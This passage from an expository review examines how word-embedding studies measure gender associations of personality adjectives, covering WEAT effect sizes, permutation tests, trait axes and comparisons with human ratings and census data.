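Each score combines two similarities or two distances, so different pairs can produce the same score. Suppose "affectionate" is 0.9 from the male terms and 0.6 from the female terms in the 1910s, which gives a relative distance of −0.3. If the score is −0.1 decades later, "affectionate" may have moved towards the male terms (distances of 0.7 and 0.6) or away from the female terms (0.9 and 0.8).

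Bhatia and Bhatia illustrate the problem with three imaginary maps. On the map for 1910, "aggressive" is closer to "man" and "affectionate" is closer to "woman". On both later maps, "aggressive" is still closer to "man", but "affectionate" is equally far from "man" and "woman", so its score is zero. This is because "affectionate" has moved on one map, and "man" and "woman" have moved on the other.

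This ambiguity is worth accepting because subtracting one distance from the other removes changes that affect both. For example, if writers start using a trait word for objects more often than for people, the word will move away from both "he" and "she". Someone who looked only at its distance from the male terms would conclude that it had become less masculine.

This makes some psychological claims untestable. Researchers can survey people about women and men separately, and may find that only beliefs about women changed. Bhatia and Bhatia acknowledge that their method can't test such a claim. Publishing both distances would help readers see how each one changed, but they still couldn't tell a change in stereotypes from a general change in how people use the word.

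A score of zero is ambiguous too, because it can mean that writers often use the adjective for both women and men or that they hardly ever use it for people.

### From single adjectives to lists

Researchers usually score a whole list by averaging the scores of its adjectives. Bhatia and Bhatia do this separately for the masculine and feminine traits on each psychological scale. Opposite scores cancel out in an average, so one adjective at 0.1 and another at −0.1 give the same result as two neutral adjectives.

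Charlesworth and colleagues also average over synonyms. "Frank" is also a man's name, which could give the adjective a male score unrelated to honesty, so they average it with "candid", "direct", "forthcoming", "honest" and "straightforward". They then combine the results from their seven corpora in a fixed-effects meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates.

The full WEAT compares two lists directly. Let X be a list of masculine traits and Y an equally long list of feminine traits, and let s be the cosine difference for each trait. The test statistic is the sum for one list minus the sum for the other:

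S = sum of s over X − sum of s over Y

The effect size compares the averages and divides by the standard deviation of s across all the traits in both lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / SD of s over X and Y together

Suppose "ambitious" scores 0.02, "forceful" 0.01, "tender" −0.01 and "gentle" −0.02. Then S is 0.06. The average is 0.015 for the first two words and −0.015 for the last two, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.0158, so d is 1.90.

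By the usual conventions for Cohen's d, a common measure of the difference between two groups, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect of 1.90 therefore looks very large, even though the averages differ by only 0.03 on a scale of cosines. This is because d measures the difference between the two lists relative to the spread of the scores, not the absolute size of the difference. If every score in the example were ten times as large, d would still be 1.90.

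The value of d also doesn't depend on where zero is. Adding 0.05 to every score in the example would make all four adjectives lean male, including "gentle", but d would not change. A high effect size therefore shows only that the feminine traits lean less male than the masculine traits do, not that they are closer to the female terms than to the male terms.

### Why the effect size stops at 2

When the two lists are the same length and the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of words, the highest possible effect size is 2. This happens when all the masculine traits have one score and all the feminine traits have another. Every score is then half the difference between those two scores away from the overall average, so the standard deviation is also half the difference, and dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 2.

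With one word in each list, the effect size is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" using "womanly" and "manly" as the gender terms. The scores differed by only 0.001, but the effect size was 2. They also found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the gender terms were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man". Lists this short are unsuitable for the test, but the examples show that the effect size doesn't measure the size of the gap.

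The ceiling makes Cohen's conventions misleading for high WEAT values. Cohen's d divides by the spread within the groups and has no upper limit, whereas WEAT divides by a standard deviation that includes the gap between the lists. A Cohen's d of 0.8 corresponds to a WEAT effect of 0.74, but a Cohen's d of 4 corresponds to only 1.79.

Wolfe and colleagues examined the associations behind the effect sizes in the original WEAT tests, which used words other than trait adjectives. The test of mathematics and arts words against male and female terms had a significant effect size of 1.05. Yet the mathematics words had an average cosine of 0.10 with the male terms and 0.09 with the female terms, and the arts words averaged 0.23 and 0.24. Neither group had a significant gender association when tested by itself. In another test, young people's names seemed pleasant and old people's names unpleasant,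 with an effect size of 1.21, but both sets of names were closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones.

They recommend reporting each list's association and the underlying cosines along with the overall effect. This is good advice for trait studies, because readers could otherwise mistake a large d for evidence that masculine traits are close to men and feminine traits are close to women.

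### What the permutation test compares

WEAT's p-value comes from a permutation test. The program pools the masculine and feminine traits, divides them at random into two new lists of equal size, and recalculates S. After many such divisions, or all of them if the lists are short, the p-value is the proportion in which S is higher than the original:

p = proportion of divisions with S(random lists) > S(actual lists)

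The four adjectives in the example can be split into two pairs in only six ways, and no split gives a higher S than the real one. The formula therefore gives a p-value of zero, even though a random split has a one-in-six chance of matching the real one. With eight traits in each list there are 12,870 possible splits, so a very small p-value is stronger evidence. Because the number of words matters so much, a large effect size doesn't guarantee greater statistical significance, which *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also points out.

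A small p-value means that the labels "masculine" and "feminine" match the scores better than random labels would. The program keeps the vectors and the gender terms fixed, so the result doesn't show what would happen with another corpus, a newly trained embedding or different words for women and men. Changing the geometry of the same embedding can also change whether a result is significant. When Ono and colleagues rescaled the vectors of seven models to vary equally in all directions, more than 30% of 70 WEAT results gained or lost significance.

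We also can't safely generalise from the listed traits to all masculine or feminine traits, because psychologists didn't draw them at random from the vocabulary. Cejka and Eagly's masculine list includes "daring", "adventurous" and "courageous". Their vectors probably lie close together because the words have similar meanings, but the permutation test treats them as three separate pieces of evidence. However many words a list contains, the p-value doesn't measure how many people hold the stereotype.

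Charlesworth and colleagues shuffle the gender terms instead of the traits. They randomly regroup the words for men and women 1,000 times and count how often the effect is at least roughly as large as the original in either direction. This lets them test one trait without a second list. A significant result means the trait separates male from female terms better than it separates random groups of the same terms.

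Their standard errors were often large, which they attribute to short word lists, rare words and words that seldom occur together. They argue that a large but non-significant effect, such as 0.66 with a p-value of 0.10, is still worth describing alongside the results from other corpora. That seems reasonable for a pattern that recurs across many traits, but a single such effect is weak evidence for a claim about any one adjective.

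### Placing "woman" and "man" on a trait axis

Researchers can also reverse the measurement by making an axis out of adjectives and finding where "woman" and "man" fall on it. They average the masculine traits, average the feminine traits, and subtract one from the other:

a = mean of X − mean of Y

position(g) = g · a / ‖a‖

Here g is the vector of a gender term. If "ambitious" is (0.9, 0.3) and "gentle" is (0.3, 0.9), the axis runs from "gentle" to "ambitious". With the gender vectors from the worked example, "man" is at 0.141 on this axis and "woman" is at −0.141.

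Before we divide by the length of the axis, the gap between "man" and "woman" on this axis is (m − f) · (mean of X − mean of Y). This is also the gap between masculine and feminine traits on the ordinary gender axis, so the two gaps are not independent evidence. The reversal does add a separate position for each gender. If the gap narrows, we can see whether "man", "woman" or both have moved relative to the two groups of traits.

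Fraser and colleagues use two trait axes, one from cold to warm and one from incompetent to competent, to place many social groups on the same map. Their later model defines these axes with sentence vectors, which they get by putting adjectives into the template "These people are always ...". The warm and competent directions were negatively correlated, so the team built sentences with two adjectives, such as "smart and friendly", whose positions on both axes they could specify.

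They then removed the group names from sentences that crowd workers had written to express stereotypes, and averaged the sentences for each group. The model put 82% of the groups in the quadrant that earlier surveys suggested, compared with 45% for a method that counts words from a dictionary. This is good evidence that the axes capture warmth and competence in explicit stereotypes. The comparison doesn't test whether the vectors of the group names themselves contain those stereotypes.

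Smirnov built a single axis from Williams and Best's masculine and feminine adjectives, translated into Russian. He collected nearly 63 million posts by 913,230 users of the social network VK and replaced each singular first-person pronoun with a token that recorded the writer's gender and age. The embedding therefore gave "I" one vector for 30-year-old women and another for 30-year-old men. The women's tokens lay towards the feminine end of the axis and the men's towards the masculine end. Shuffling the adjectives between the two ends rarely produced as large a gap between the women's and men's tokens (p < 0.001).

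The gap narrowed with age because the men's tokens moved towards the middle, which an ordinary gender score would not have shown. Smirnov interprets the positions as gendered views of the self, but the vectors support a more limited reading, that women tend to write "I" in contexts similar to those of "affectionate" and "sensitive". Those contexts may include posts about family or friends in which the writer does not describe her own character.

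## Which traits lie closer to women and which to men?

In a study of everyday English, "affectionate", "gentle" and "shy" lay closest to words for women, and "strong", "independent" and "tough" closest to words for men. These extremes match stereotypes. Most traits have much smaller scores, some of them surprising. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether personality adjectives as a whole lean female or male.

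### Traits in speech, books and television

Charlesworth and colleagues trained a separate fastText embedding on each of seven corpora, then combined each trait's scores across them. Three corpora contain speech: children aged about three talking to their parents, parents talking to their children, and adults talking on the telephone in 1990 and 1991. Two contain books, mostly from before 1923, and two contain film and television scripts. Each of these pairs has one corpus for children and one for adults.

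Of the 170 traits, 72% had a combined score beyond 0.1 in either direction, 47% beyond 0.2 and 29% beyond 0.3. The researchers treat 0.1 as a small effect because scores of this kind are about half the size of Cohen's d. They conclude that gendered traits are pervasive in English. However, most of the individual scores were not statistically significant. Scores this noisy will often fall beyond 0.1 by chance, so 72% probably overestimates the share of traits with a real gender association.

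Seventy-six percent of the traits were closer to women than to men. The reported margin of error is 69% to 83%, but it was calculated as if the traits were independent. All 170 scores use the same words for women and men, so a quirk in those words could push many traits the same way.

The ten most male traits were, in order, "strong", "serious", "frank", "stable", "independent", "tough", "responsible", "upright", "verbal" and "practical". The ten most female were, in order, "retiring", "pleasant", "affectionate", "gentle", "shy", "feminine", "worried", "patient", "friendly" and "tense". The male traits mostly describe strength and reliability, while the female traits include both warmth and anxiety.

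Away from the two ends, the ranking fits the stereotypes less well. "Generous" and "cooperative" leaned male, and "competitive" leaned female. "Ambitious", which the Bem Sex Role Inventory classes as masculine, ranked 138th of 170 from the male end, next to "kind". The general female lean can't explain this, since "ambitious" was more female than four fifths of the other traits. Each trait's score also includes five synonyms, which may have affected the result.

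The rankings also varied a great deal between corpora, as the top three traits at each end show.

| Corpus | Most female | Most male |
|---|---|---|
| Small children's speech | careless, shy, lazy | rigid, controlled, tough |
| Parents' speech to children | worried, cold, helpless | strong, serious, responsible |
| Children's books | mature, feminine, charming | independent, noisy, sly |
| Children's films and television | affectionate, polite, feminine | deep, sarcastic, meek |
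| Adults' telephone calls | pleasant, happy, playful | polished, stable, resigned |
| Adults' books | tender, feminine, affectionate | responsible, competitive, accurate |
| Adults' films and television | sarcastic, friendly, pleasant | grumpy, creative, proud |

"Sarcastic" was the most female trait in adults' films and television but the second most male in children's. "Pleasant" was more stable, ranking among the six most female traits in four of the seven corpora. "Strong" and "independent" were each among the six most male traits in three corpora. The phrase "robust consistency" in the paper's title fits the general pattern but overstates how consistent individual traits were.

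On average, traits leaned 0.16 further towards women in the adult corpora than in the children's. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that children may therefore hear and use more gender-equal language. But the average lean is a poor measure of stereotyping, because traits that lean towards men cancel out traits that lean towards women.

### Are women "wonderful" in text?

The same researchers compared 14 good words, such as "happiness", "honest" and "cheerful", with 14 bad ones, such as "torture", "disease" and "killer". Across the seven corpora, the good words were associated more with women and the bad words more with men, with a WEAT effect size of 0.53. The effect was largest in small children's speech, at 0.96, and slightly reversed in children's films and television, at −0.19.

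Psychologists had already found that people tend to evaluate women more favourably than men, which they call the "women are wonderful" effect. Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic reviewed the evidence for it in 1994. The pattern may seem odd because people usually associate good qualities with higher-status groups.

The embedding result only loosely supports the effect, because few of the 28 words describe character. The bad list includes "murder", "killer", "death" and "die". If stories and conversations link men with violence more often, these words will lean male even if nobody thinks worse of men in general. The trait rankings are also mixed. "Weak", "careless" and "nervous" were well towards the female end, while "honest" and "brave" leaned male.

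Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, ran a broader test on GloVe and fastText embeddings of web text. They used about 20,000 words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant the word is), arousal (how active or exciting) and dominance (how much control it suggests). Words more strongly associated with women tended to be rated as more pleasant, and words more strongly associated with men as more arousing and dominant.

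The correlations are small. The correlation between leaning female and pleasantness was 0.07 in GloVe and 0.14 in fastText, so a word's gender score accounts for 2% or less of the variation in how pleasant people find words. Among the most strongly gendered words, it rose to 0.17 and 0.22. The correlation between leaning male and dominance was 0.20 in GloVe but only 0.07 in fastText. With nearly 20,000 words, even correlations this small are statistically significant. They suggest that pleasantness and dominance are distinct, and that any advantage women have in text is limited to pleasantness.

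### Web text leans the other way

Bailey and colleagues found that traits were closer overall to words for men than to words for women. They used a fastText embedding of web text and calculated each trait's average cosine similarity to 38 words for women and to 36 words for men. Across 538 traits, the average similarity was 0.013 higher for the words for men, with an effect size of 0.286. Traits were still closer to the words for men when the researchers used GloVe instead of fastText, when they used biomedical writing instead of web text, and when they left out words such as "he" that can refer to a person of unknown gender.

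They also predicted that stereotypes would affect words for women more than words for men. They reasoned that if writers treat men as people in general, words for men should appear in contexts similar to those of any trait word, from "brave" to "compassionate". Words for women should be similar mainly to words for traits that people consider typical of women.

The six coders each labelled half the traits without knowing about this prediction. For the 145 traits that counted as stereotypical, words for women were closer to the feminine traits than to the masculine ones, by 0.016. Words for men were closer to the masculine traits, but only by 0.003, which was not significant. With the 178 traits from the stereotype literature, the gaps were 0.014 for women and 0.002 for men.

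The statistical evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it seems. The two larger gaps were only just significant, with p-values of 0.039 and 0.049. Bailey and colleagues also report a highly significant interaction between the gender of the words and the gender of the traits, which shows that the traits lean in stereotypical directions. But a symmetrical pattern, with a gap of about 0.009 on each side, would produce the same interaction. The gaps of 0.016 and 0.003 each have a standard error of 0.007, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The pattern also appeared with a set of verbs, which makes chance less likely, although that test used the same embedding and the same words for women and men.

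The remaining 393 traits counted towards the overall male lean but not towards this comparison. They are not all neutral, because one coder's disagreement was enough to put a trait in this group. The male lean was a little larger for all 538 traits (0.013) than for the 178 stereotyped ones (0.009), so neutral traits may lean male at least as much as gendered ones. However, the two lists also differ in other ways.

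In much older work, Lenton and colleagues found no significant stereotyping of traits, but their average similarities also show a male lean.

| Traits | Similarity to "man", "he", "him" | Similarity to "woman", "she", "her" |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine, such as "gentle" and "emotional" | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Neutral, such as "truthful" and "tactful" | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Masculine, such as "ambitious" and "forceful" | 0.15 | 0.10 |

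All three groups of traits, even the feminine one, were closer to the male terms than to the female terms. The gap was smallest for the feminine traits, as the stereotype would suggest, but the male terms were also closer to feminine traits than to masculine ones. Words for feminine traits may occur more often in writing about people. "Affectionate" nearly always describes a person or an animal, whereas "bold" can describe a colour and "crude" can describe oil.

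This offers another explanation for the asymmetry in Bailey and colleagues' results. If feminine traits are closer to words for people of either gender, the gap will be wider for words for women and narrower for words for men, so the same pattern would appear even if stereotypes affected both genders equally.

### Most common words lean male

Caliskan and colleagues also measured the most frequent words of every kind, not just traits. In GloVe, 93% of the top 100 words were closer to men than to women, as were 77% of the top 1,000, 65% of the top 10,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. In fastText, the proportion was 65% for the top 1,000 and 57% for the top 100,000.

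This is compatible with Charlesworth and colleagues' finding that 76% of traits lean female, because few of the 1,000 most frequent words in English describe character, and different kinds of words can lean in different directions in the same text. They also found that 62% of 82 occupations leaned male in the same seven corpora, with the same words for women and men, so the female lean among traits can't just be a shift that affected every word.

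However, Bailey and colleagues found that traits lean male too, in web text from the same 2017 collection that Caliskan and colleagues used for fastText, so the type of word isn't the whole explanation. The source of the text may matter more. The choice of gender terms may also matter. Charlesworth and colleagues' list includes many family words, such as "mommy", "sis" and "grandma", while Bailey and colleagues removed words with strong links to personal relationships. The two studies also used different traits, and only one of them averaged over synonyms, so we can't tell which difference reversed the result.

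Caliskan and colleagues then compared the parts of speech among words that leaned clearly towards one gender. In GloVe, 113 of the 1,000 most frequent female-leaning words were adjectives, compared with 66 of the 1,000 most frequent male-leaning words. In fastText, the numbers were 63 and 46. In both embeddings, the female-leaning lists also contained more adjectives when the lists were extended to 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 words.

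Adjectives can be a larger share of the female-leaning words even if most gendered adjectives lean male. The two lists are the same length, but far more words lean male than female. Among the 10,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 1,229 leaned female and 2,686 leaned male by at least 0.5. If adjectives made up 11.3% of the first group and 6.6% of the second, as in the lists of 1,000, there would be about 139 female-leaning adjectives and 177 male-leaning ones.

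The researchers also grouped the 1,000 most frequent words associated with each gender into clusters with similar vectors. Most of the clusters had little to do with personality. The female ones included cooking, fashion, health and two groups of sexual words, and the male ones included sport, war, religion and large technology companies. One female cluster, about beauty and appearance, contained "charming", "delicate" and "romantic" along with "necklace" and "perfume". "Delicate" may lean female partly because it describes jewellery and fabrics, and the score alone doesn't distinguish that use from descriptions of women's characters.

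### Verbs and adverbs lean male, but adjectives do not

Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) studied word types on a much larger scale in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*. They measured the gender associations of about 40,000 words and 63,000 phrases in 12 models, ranging from word2vec to a recent OpenAI embedding model. In each model, they scored the terms on a gender axis built from five word pairs: man/woman, him/her, he/she, male/female and boy/girl.

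The main question was whether abstract words lean male. People had already rated how concrete (like "rock") or abstract (like "justice") each term was. More abstract terms leaned more male, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the 12 models. For single words the correlation was only 0.09, and one model showed a slight reversal.

To compare word types, the researchers left out grammatical words and words for people, such as "waitress". They expressed each score in standard deviations from the model's average to combine the 12 models. Verbs scored 0.18 on the male side and adverbs 0.22, and both leaned male in all 12 models. Nouns for physical things scored 0.12 on the female side. Adjectives are also fairly abstract but did not lean male, so abstractness can't be the only reason for the difference.

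In this comparison, a score of zero means that a word has the same gender lean as the average term in that model, not that it is equally close to "man" and "woman". If the average term leans male, as common words do in web text, an adjective with a score of zero also leans male. The finding is therefore compatible with Bailey and colleagues' result and doesn't show that traits lean female.

The newer result is harder to reconcile with Caliskan and colleagues' results for adverbs. In GloVe, they found 133 adverbs among the 10,000 most frequent female-leaning words and 45 among the male-leaning ones, but in fastText they found 55 among the female-leaning words and 69 among the male-leaning ones. The newer result seems more reliable because it averages over 2,622 adverbs and is the same in every model, while the older comparison uses few adverbs and changes direction between embeddings.

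Guilbeault and Desikan connect their finding to the stereotype that men are active and women passive, since verbs describe actions and adverbs describe how people perform them. The connection is plausible for some verbs, but many verbs describe passive states, and adverbs such as "theoretically" and "nevertheless" don't describe actions. A preference for certain topics in writing by or about men could produce the same pattern.

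### Women as the marked category

Several of these researchers explain their results by saying that women are the marked category. Linguists call a form unmarked if it is the ordinary one and marked if it signals a special case. "Lion" can refer to any lion, for example, but "lioness" only to a female. The theory is that people similarly treat men as ordinary human beings and women as a special kind whom they need to describe in more detail.

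Most traits leaned female in the corpora Charlesworth and colleagues studied. They explain that writers and speakers may describe women more often, which would make trait words appear more often in contexts where women appear. Caliskan and colleagues offer the same explanation for the larger share of adjectives among female-leaning words.

Bailey and colleagues begin with the same theory but predict the opposite. They argue that if men are the default human beings, words for human traits should be closer to words for men. Each argument makes sense separately, but together they let the theory fit an overall lean in either direction. Neither the 76% of traits that leaned female nor the male lean in web text is therefore much evidence for the theory.

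Bailey and colleagues have better evidence from a test that doesn't involve traits. They found that 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", were closer to words for men than to words for women, with an effect size of 0.465. The result held when they left out "he" and other masculine words that can refer to anyone. The theory that the default human being is a man clearly predicts this result, and it would be hard to reconcile with "person" being closer to "she".

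April Bailey and another colleague have developed a related idea, that people think of men as many different things and of women as one. Guilbeault and Desikan tested it with about 11 million pictures from Google Images. Searches for more male-leaning words returned pictures of a wider range of objects, but the correlation was only 0.09 when they measured the words' gender in text and 0.10 when they used the proportion of male faces in the pictures. Gender therefore accounts for at most about 1% of the variation.

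Lenton and colleagues found something closer to the reverse for roles such as "nurse" and "engineer". Male terms were noticeably less similar to feminine roles than to other roles. The corresponding gap for female terms and masculine roles was smaller, so "man" is the narrower category on this measure. The researchers suggest that efforts to broaden ideas about women have had some success, and that ideas about men have changed less.

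The evidence that men are the default is fairly good for words such as "person". But the idea of a male default only weakly explains which personality adjectives lean female, because it doesn't account for why "gentle" should lean further than "honest". Stereotypes about warmth and strength explain that difference more directly.

### Traits attached to individual politicians

All the scores so far compare general words for women and men. Andrich and Domahidi (2023), in *A Leader and a Lady?*, looked at the traits associated with 516 American politicians, 103 of them women. They trained an embedding on 13.9 million Facebook comments posted in reply to members of Congress. Before training, they replaced every version of each politician's name with a single label, so that "Donald Trump" and "President Trump" contributed to the same vector.

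They then measured how close each politician was to groups of traits. Some groups contained feminine and masculine stereotypes about personality, thinking and appearance. Others contained leadership, competence, integrity and empathy, which voters look for in a politician.

Commenters discussed female politicians in terms of their personality and appearance, but also associated them with leadership, competence and empathy. Leadership is stereotypically masculine, but its association with these women fits social role theory, since someone who comments on a senator's page already knows that she is a leader.

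The most famous politicians were an exception. Donald Trump's name was closer than Hillary Clinton's to masculine traits and to traits useful in politics. Andrich and Domahidi see this as evidence that people associate the highest positions with men. But a comparison of two people can't show that. Trump won the presidency and Clinton lost, so words about leadership may be close to his name because of the office he held.

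The study's main strength is that it covers hundreds of real people, including many who are not well known. However, it includes anyone mentioned at least ten times, and ten mentions are very few for learning a reliable vector. The results for the whole group are therefore more trustworthy than the position of any one obscure politician.

### How race and class change the picture

Writers may associate a trait with rich women but not with poor women. In *Extracting Intersectional Stereotypes from Embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) developed a procedure for studying such combinations of gender with class or race. It scores each trait twice, for example once between men and women and once between White and Black people. The two scores sort the traits into four groups, so a trait that leans towards men and towards White people counts as a trait of White men.

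In English web text, 59% of the traits went to White men and only 5% to Black women. So most of the traits leaned male, as Bailey and colleagues also found for web text, whereas the earlier study of seven corpora found a female lean. Combinations that included rich people tended to have traits that were more positive and suggested more warmth, competence and dominance.

A score for "woman" alone would hide these differences. But because the procedure combines two separate scores, it can't find a stereotype that exists only for a particular combination. If writers often described Black women as "loud" but didn't use the word especially often for women or Black people in general, neither score would be high and the procedure would miss the association.

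Clustering words can reveal associations that no one set out to test. In Caliskan and colleagues' GloVe embedding, the word "Asian" was associated more with women than with men and fell into one of the clusters of sexual words. The researchers see this as a sign of bias involving both race and gender. The association probably comes more from the large amount of pornography on the web, where "Asian" is a common label for videos of women, than from how people describe Asian women's personalities.

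## Do the scores match what people believe about women and men?

The gender scores of adjectives usually agree only weakly with people's ratings. In the best-known comparison, the scores explain about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Scores for occupations can match people's ratings much more closely, and researchers can also check them against employment statistics. There are no such statistics for character, so even a perfect match with people's ratings would not show whether a score reflects a stereotype or a real difference between women and men.

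### Adjectives and occupations

Garg and colleagues compared the scores of 230 adjectives with Williams and Best's ratings from 1977 and 1990. Both relationships were statistically significant (p < 0.0002), with an r² of at least 0.095. In the weaker comparison, one set of numbers therefore accounted for about 10% of the variation in the other.

An r² of 0.095 corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. If the scores and the human ratings both roughly follow a bell curve, they would put two randomly chosen adjectives in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The small p-value shows that the relationship is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't measure how strong the relationship is. The 2017 preprint said that the scores effectively capture human stereotypes of adjectives. The published version adds "although noisily", which is fairer.

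Crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was, and the r² between their ratings and the embedding's scores was as high as 0.66. At that level, the ratings and scores would put about 80% of pairs of occupations in the same order. But this result came from the Google News embedding, while the adjective results came from embeddings of historical text. The preprint by Garg and colleagues includes several other comparisons for occupations, which make the difference between occupations and adjectives look smaller.

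| Words | Compared with | Text | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations that crowd workers rated | Crowd ratings | Google News | 0.66 |
| The same occupations | Census | Google News | 0.41 |
| Full list of occupations | Census | Google News | 0.46 |
| Full list of occupations | Census | Web pages | 0.13 |
| Full list of occupations | Census | Wikipedia and newswire | 0.09 |
| Full list of occupations | Census | Historical text, 1970s | 0.14 |
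| Full list of occupations | Census | Historical text, 1990s | 0.11 |
| 230 adjectives | Williams and Best's ratings | Historical text, 1970s and 1990s | at least 0.095 |

In the historical embeddings, the scores for occupations matched the census hardly better than the scores for adjectives matched people's ratings. Much of the gap between 0.66 and 0.095 may therefore come from the choice of embeddings, not from a difference between occupations and traits. A fairer test would compare people's ratings of the adjectives with scores from the Google News vectors.

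The scoring rule may also partly explain the mismatch. Richie, Zou and Bhatia (2019), in *Distributional semantic representations predict high-level human judgment in seven diverse behavioral domains*, asked people for 14 kinds of judgment, including how masculine and how feminine various traits were. They first predicted the ratings from each word's similarity to words for the two ends of the scale, which is essentially how a gender score works. The correlation with people's ratings averaged 0.30 across the 14 judgments. They then fitted a regression to the ratings, giving a separate weight to each of the 300 numbers in a word's vector. The average correlation rose to 0.77 for words not used in the fitting.

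These averages include judgments about foods, brands and risks, so the figures for traits alone may differ. Still, the vectors clearly contain information that a simple similarity score misses. But a trained regression isn't necessarily a better measure of stereotypes in text, because it could learn from the raters that aggressive traits are masculine, and from the vectors only that "hostile" resembles "aggressive". It would then predict that "hostile" is masculine even if the corpus never linked hostility with men.

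### Which beliefs embeddings recover best

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, compared 12 embeddings with survey answers about kinds of people, such as nurses, bullies and senators. In their own survey, 247 people rated 57 kinds of people on 17 scales, including good to bad, powerless to powerful, and "always male" to "always female". The researchers also used three older sets of ratings. Across all the data, the average correlation between embeddings and surveys was 0.32.

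The choice of scale mattered more than the choice of formula or embedding. The embeddings recovered some scales well, including gender, but not race or age. But the list of people included "brother", "sister", "lady" and "guy", whose gender is part of their meaning, and Joseph and Morgan acknowledge that a different list might have put race ahead of gender. Their result shows that embeddings can be used to identify which of these words refer to men, but it doesn't show whether they capture which traits people consider masculine.

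Their explanation is more useful for traits. Embeddings did best on scales where average ratings varied most between the kinds of people being rated, with a correlation of 0.91 between this variation and accuracy. When ratings are close together, even small errors in the vectors can change the order of the words. People may rate a nurse and a carpenter very differently for gender, but "tidy" and "curious" only slightly differently.

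Joseph and Morgan also checked whether the embeddings matched individual beliefs, for example by placing boys as younger than judges if people did. With the best method for each scale, the embeddings matched people's order in 74.9% of comparisons in the new survey. The figure was 82.1% for the gender of occupations but only 71.4% for the personalities of people in various occupations and from various countries. Accuracy was almost perfect for the most extreme beliefs and much less predictable for beliefs near the middle of a scale.

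We should therefore trust the scores of adjectives that people consider strongly gendered, such as "gentle", more than the order of the many adjectives in between. But we need people's ratings to know which adjectives these are, because an unusual use of a word can also give it an extreme score.

### Chinese adjectives match only on the feminine side

A study of Chinese word embeddings found a closer match overall, but the match came entirely from adjectives that people considered feminine. Jiao and Luo (2021), in *Gender Bias Hidden Behind Chinese Word Embeddings*, trained two embeddings on about 375 million words of online news. They scored 466 adjectives on a gender axis from "she" to "he" and compared the scores with an existing survey in which 116 people rated the same adjectives from 1 (more female) to 5 (more male).

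| Adjectives | Ordinary CBOW embedding | Embedding that also uses characters |
|---|---|---|
| All 466 | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| 153 that people rated as more female | 0.673 | 0.628 |
| 304 that people rated as more male | 0.036 | 0.020 |

The numbers are correlations with people's ratings. The second embedding combines each word's vector with vectors for its characters, which might help because characters can carry hints about gender. The word for "demure", for example, begins with a character that usually describes women. The second embedding did slightly better than the first on the full list but slightly worse on both halves, so these results give little reason to prefer it.

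The difference between the two halves is much larger. How feminine people found an adjective predicted its score fairly well, but how masculine they found it did not predict its score at all. Jiao and Luo also write that only a third of the male-rated adjectives leaned male in the embedding. That can't be right, because 283 of the 466 adjectives leaned male in the ordinary embedding. Even if those 283 included all 162 female-rated and neutral adjectives, the other 121 would be male-rated, which is 40% of the male-rated adjectives. The correlations don't depend on this count.

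The researchers suggest that some adjectives once used for men have become neutral in writing, while people still answer surveys according to the older usage. This is possible, but they didn't test it. They also note that people's ratings were concentrated between 2.5 and 3.5, and wonder whether people understated their real views. Understatement alone wouldn't explain the results, because it should have affected the feminine adjectives too.

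Another possibility is that "he" is a poor marker of masculinity. In written Chinese, "he" can also refer to a person of unknown gender, while "she" refers only to women. Bailey and colleagues found a similar pattern in English, where stereotypes seemed to affect words for women more than words for men, although that difference could have been due to chance.

### How women and men describe themselves

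Smirnov checked his Russian embedding against how people rate themselves, rather than what they believe about women and men in general. The embedding had separate vectors for "I" as used by women and by men. He cites a study of 62 countries in which women rated themselves higher on stereotypically feminine traits and men on masculine ones. The two vectors differed in the same direction on his axis of translated adjectives.

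Smirnov checked only whether the two genders fell on the expected sides, which is a weaker test than comparing individual adjectives. The result doesn't show whether the embedding's scores for "ambitious" or "sensitive" match people's beliefs. The adjectives also came from ratings by American students, and some may have different connotations in Russian.

The result held up well when he changed the method. He could reproduce it with one pass through the text, with a 100-megabyte sample, and with vectors of 50 to 300 numbers. The finding that the gap narrows with age is harder to check, because surveys usually rely on students.

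### Traits have no census

For occupations, researchers can separate stereotypes from facts to some extent, because the census records how many women do each job. Garg and colleagues used one regression to predict the gender scores from both crowd workers' ratings and the proportion of women in each occupation. The ratings remained strongly related to the scores (p < 0.00001), but the census figures added nothing significant (p > 0.2).

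They also measured how far each job's score differed from what census data on its workforce would predict, and did the same for crowd workers' ratings. The two differences had a correlation of 0.65, so when a job's score was more female than its workforce would suggest, its crowd rating tended to be too.

This is good evidence that occupations' scores contain something like a stereotype. It isn't conclusive, because the census counts everyone in a job while the news covers only some of them. If the lawyers in news stories are more often men than lawyers in general are, a news embedding could reflect that difference. Crowd workers who follow the news might also overestimate how many lawyers are men.

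Even this imperfect separation is impossible for traits. No one can count how many gentle people are women, as the census does for nurses. People can rate their own gentleness on a personality questionnaire, but the same stereotype may influence their answers. A woman who has often heard that women are gentle may rate herself as gentler than a man who behaves just as she does. So if "gentle" leans female, we can't say how much of the lean is accurate and how much is exaggeration.

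The ratings also have problems. Williams and Best asked students, who may not share the views of the people who wrote the books in a historical corpus. *Stereotypically thinking*, which collected ratings for gendered nouns in Polish and English, found that women rated stereotypically feminine English nouns as slightly more feminine than men did. It also found that pleasant words received higher femininity ratings. If pleasant words are also more associated with women in the text, pleasantness could explain part of any agreement between ratings and scores.

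Bailey and colleagues also point out that asking someone which gender a trait is typical of makes them think about gender, whereas most writers are thinking about something else. Respondents may adjust their answers to seem fair, or exaggerate a difference because the question implies one.

### People's words can disagree with their own ratings

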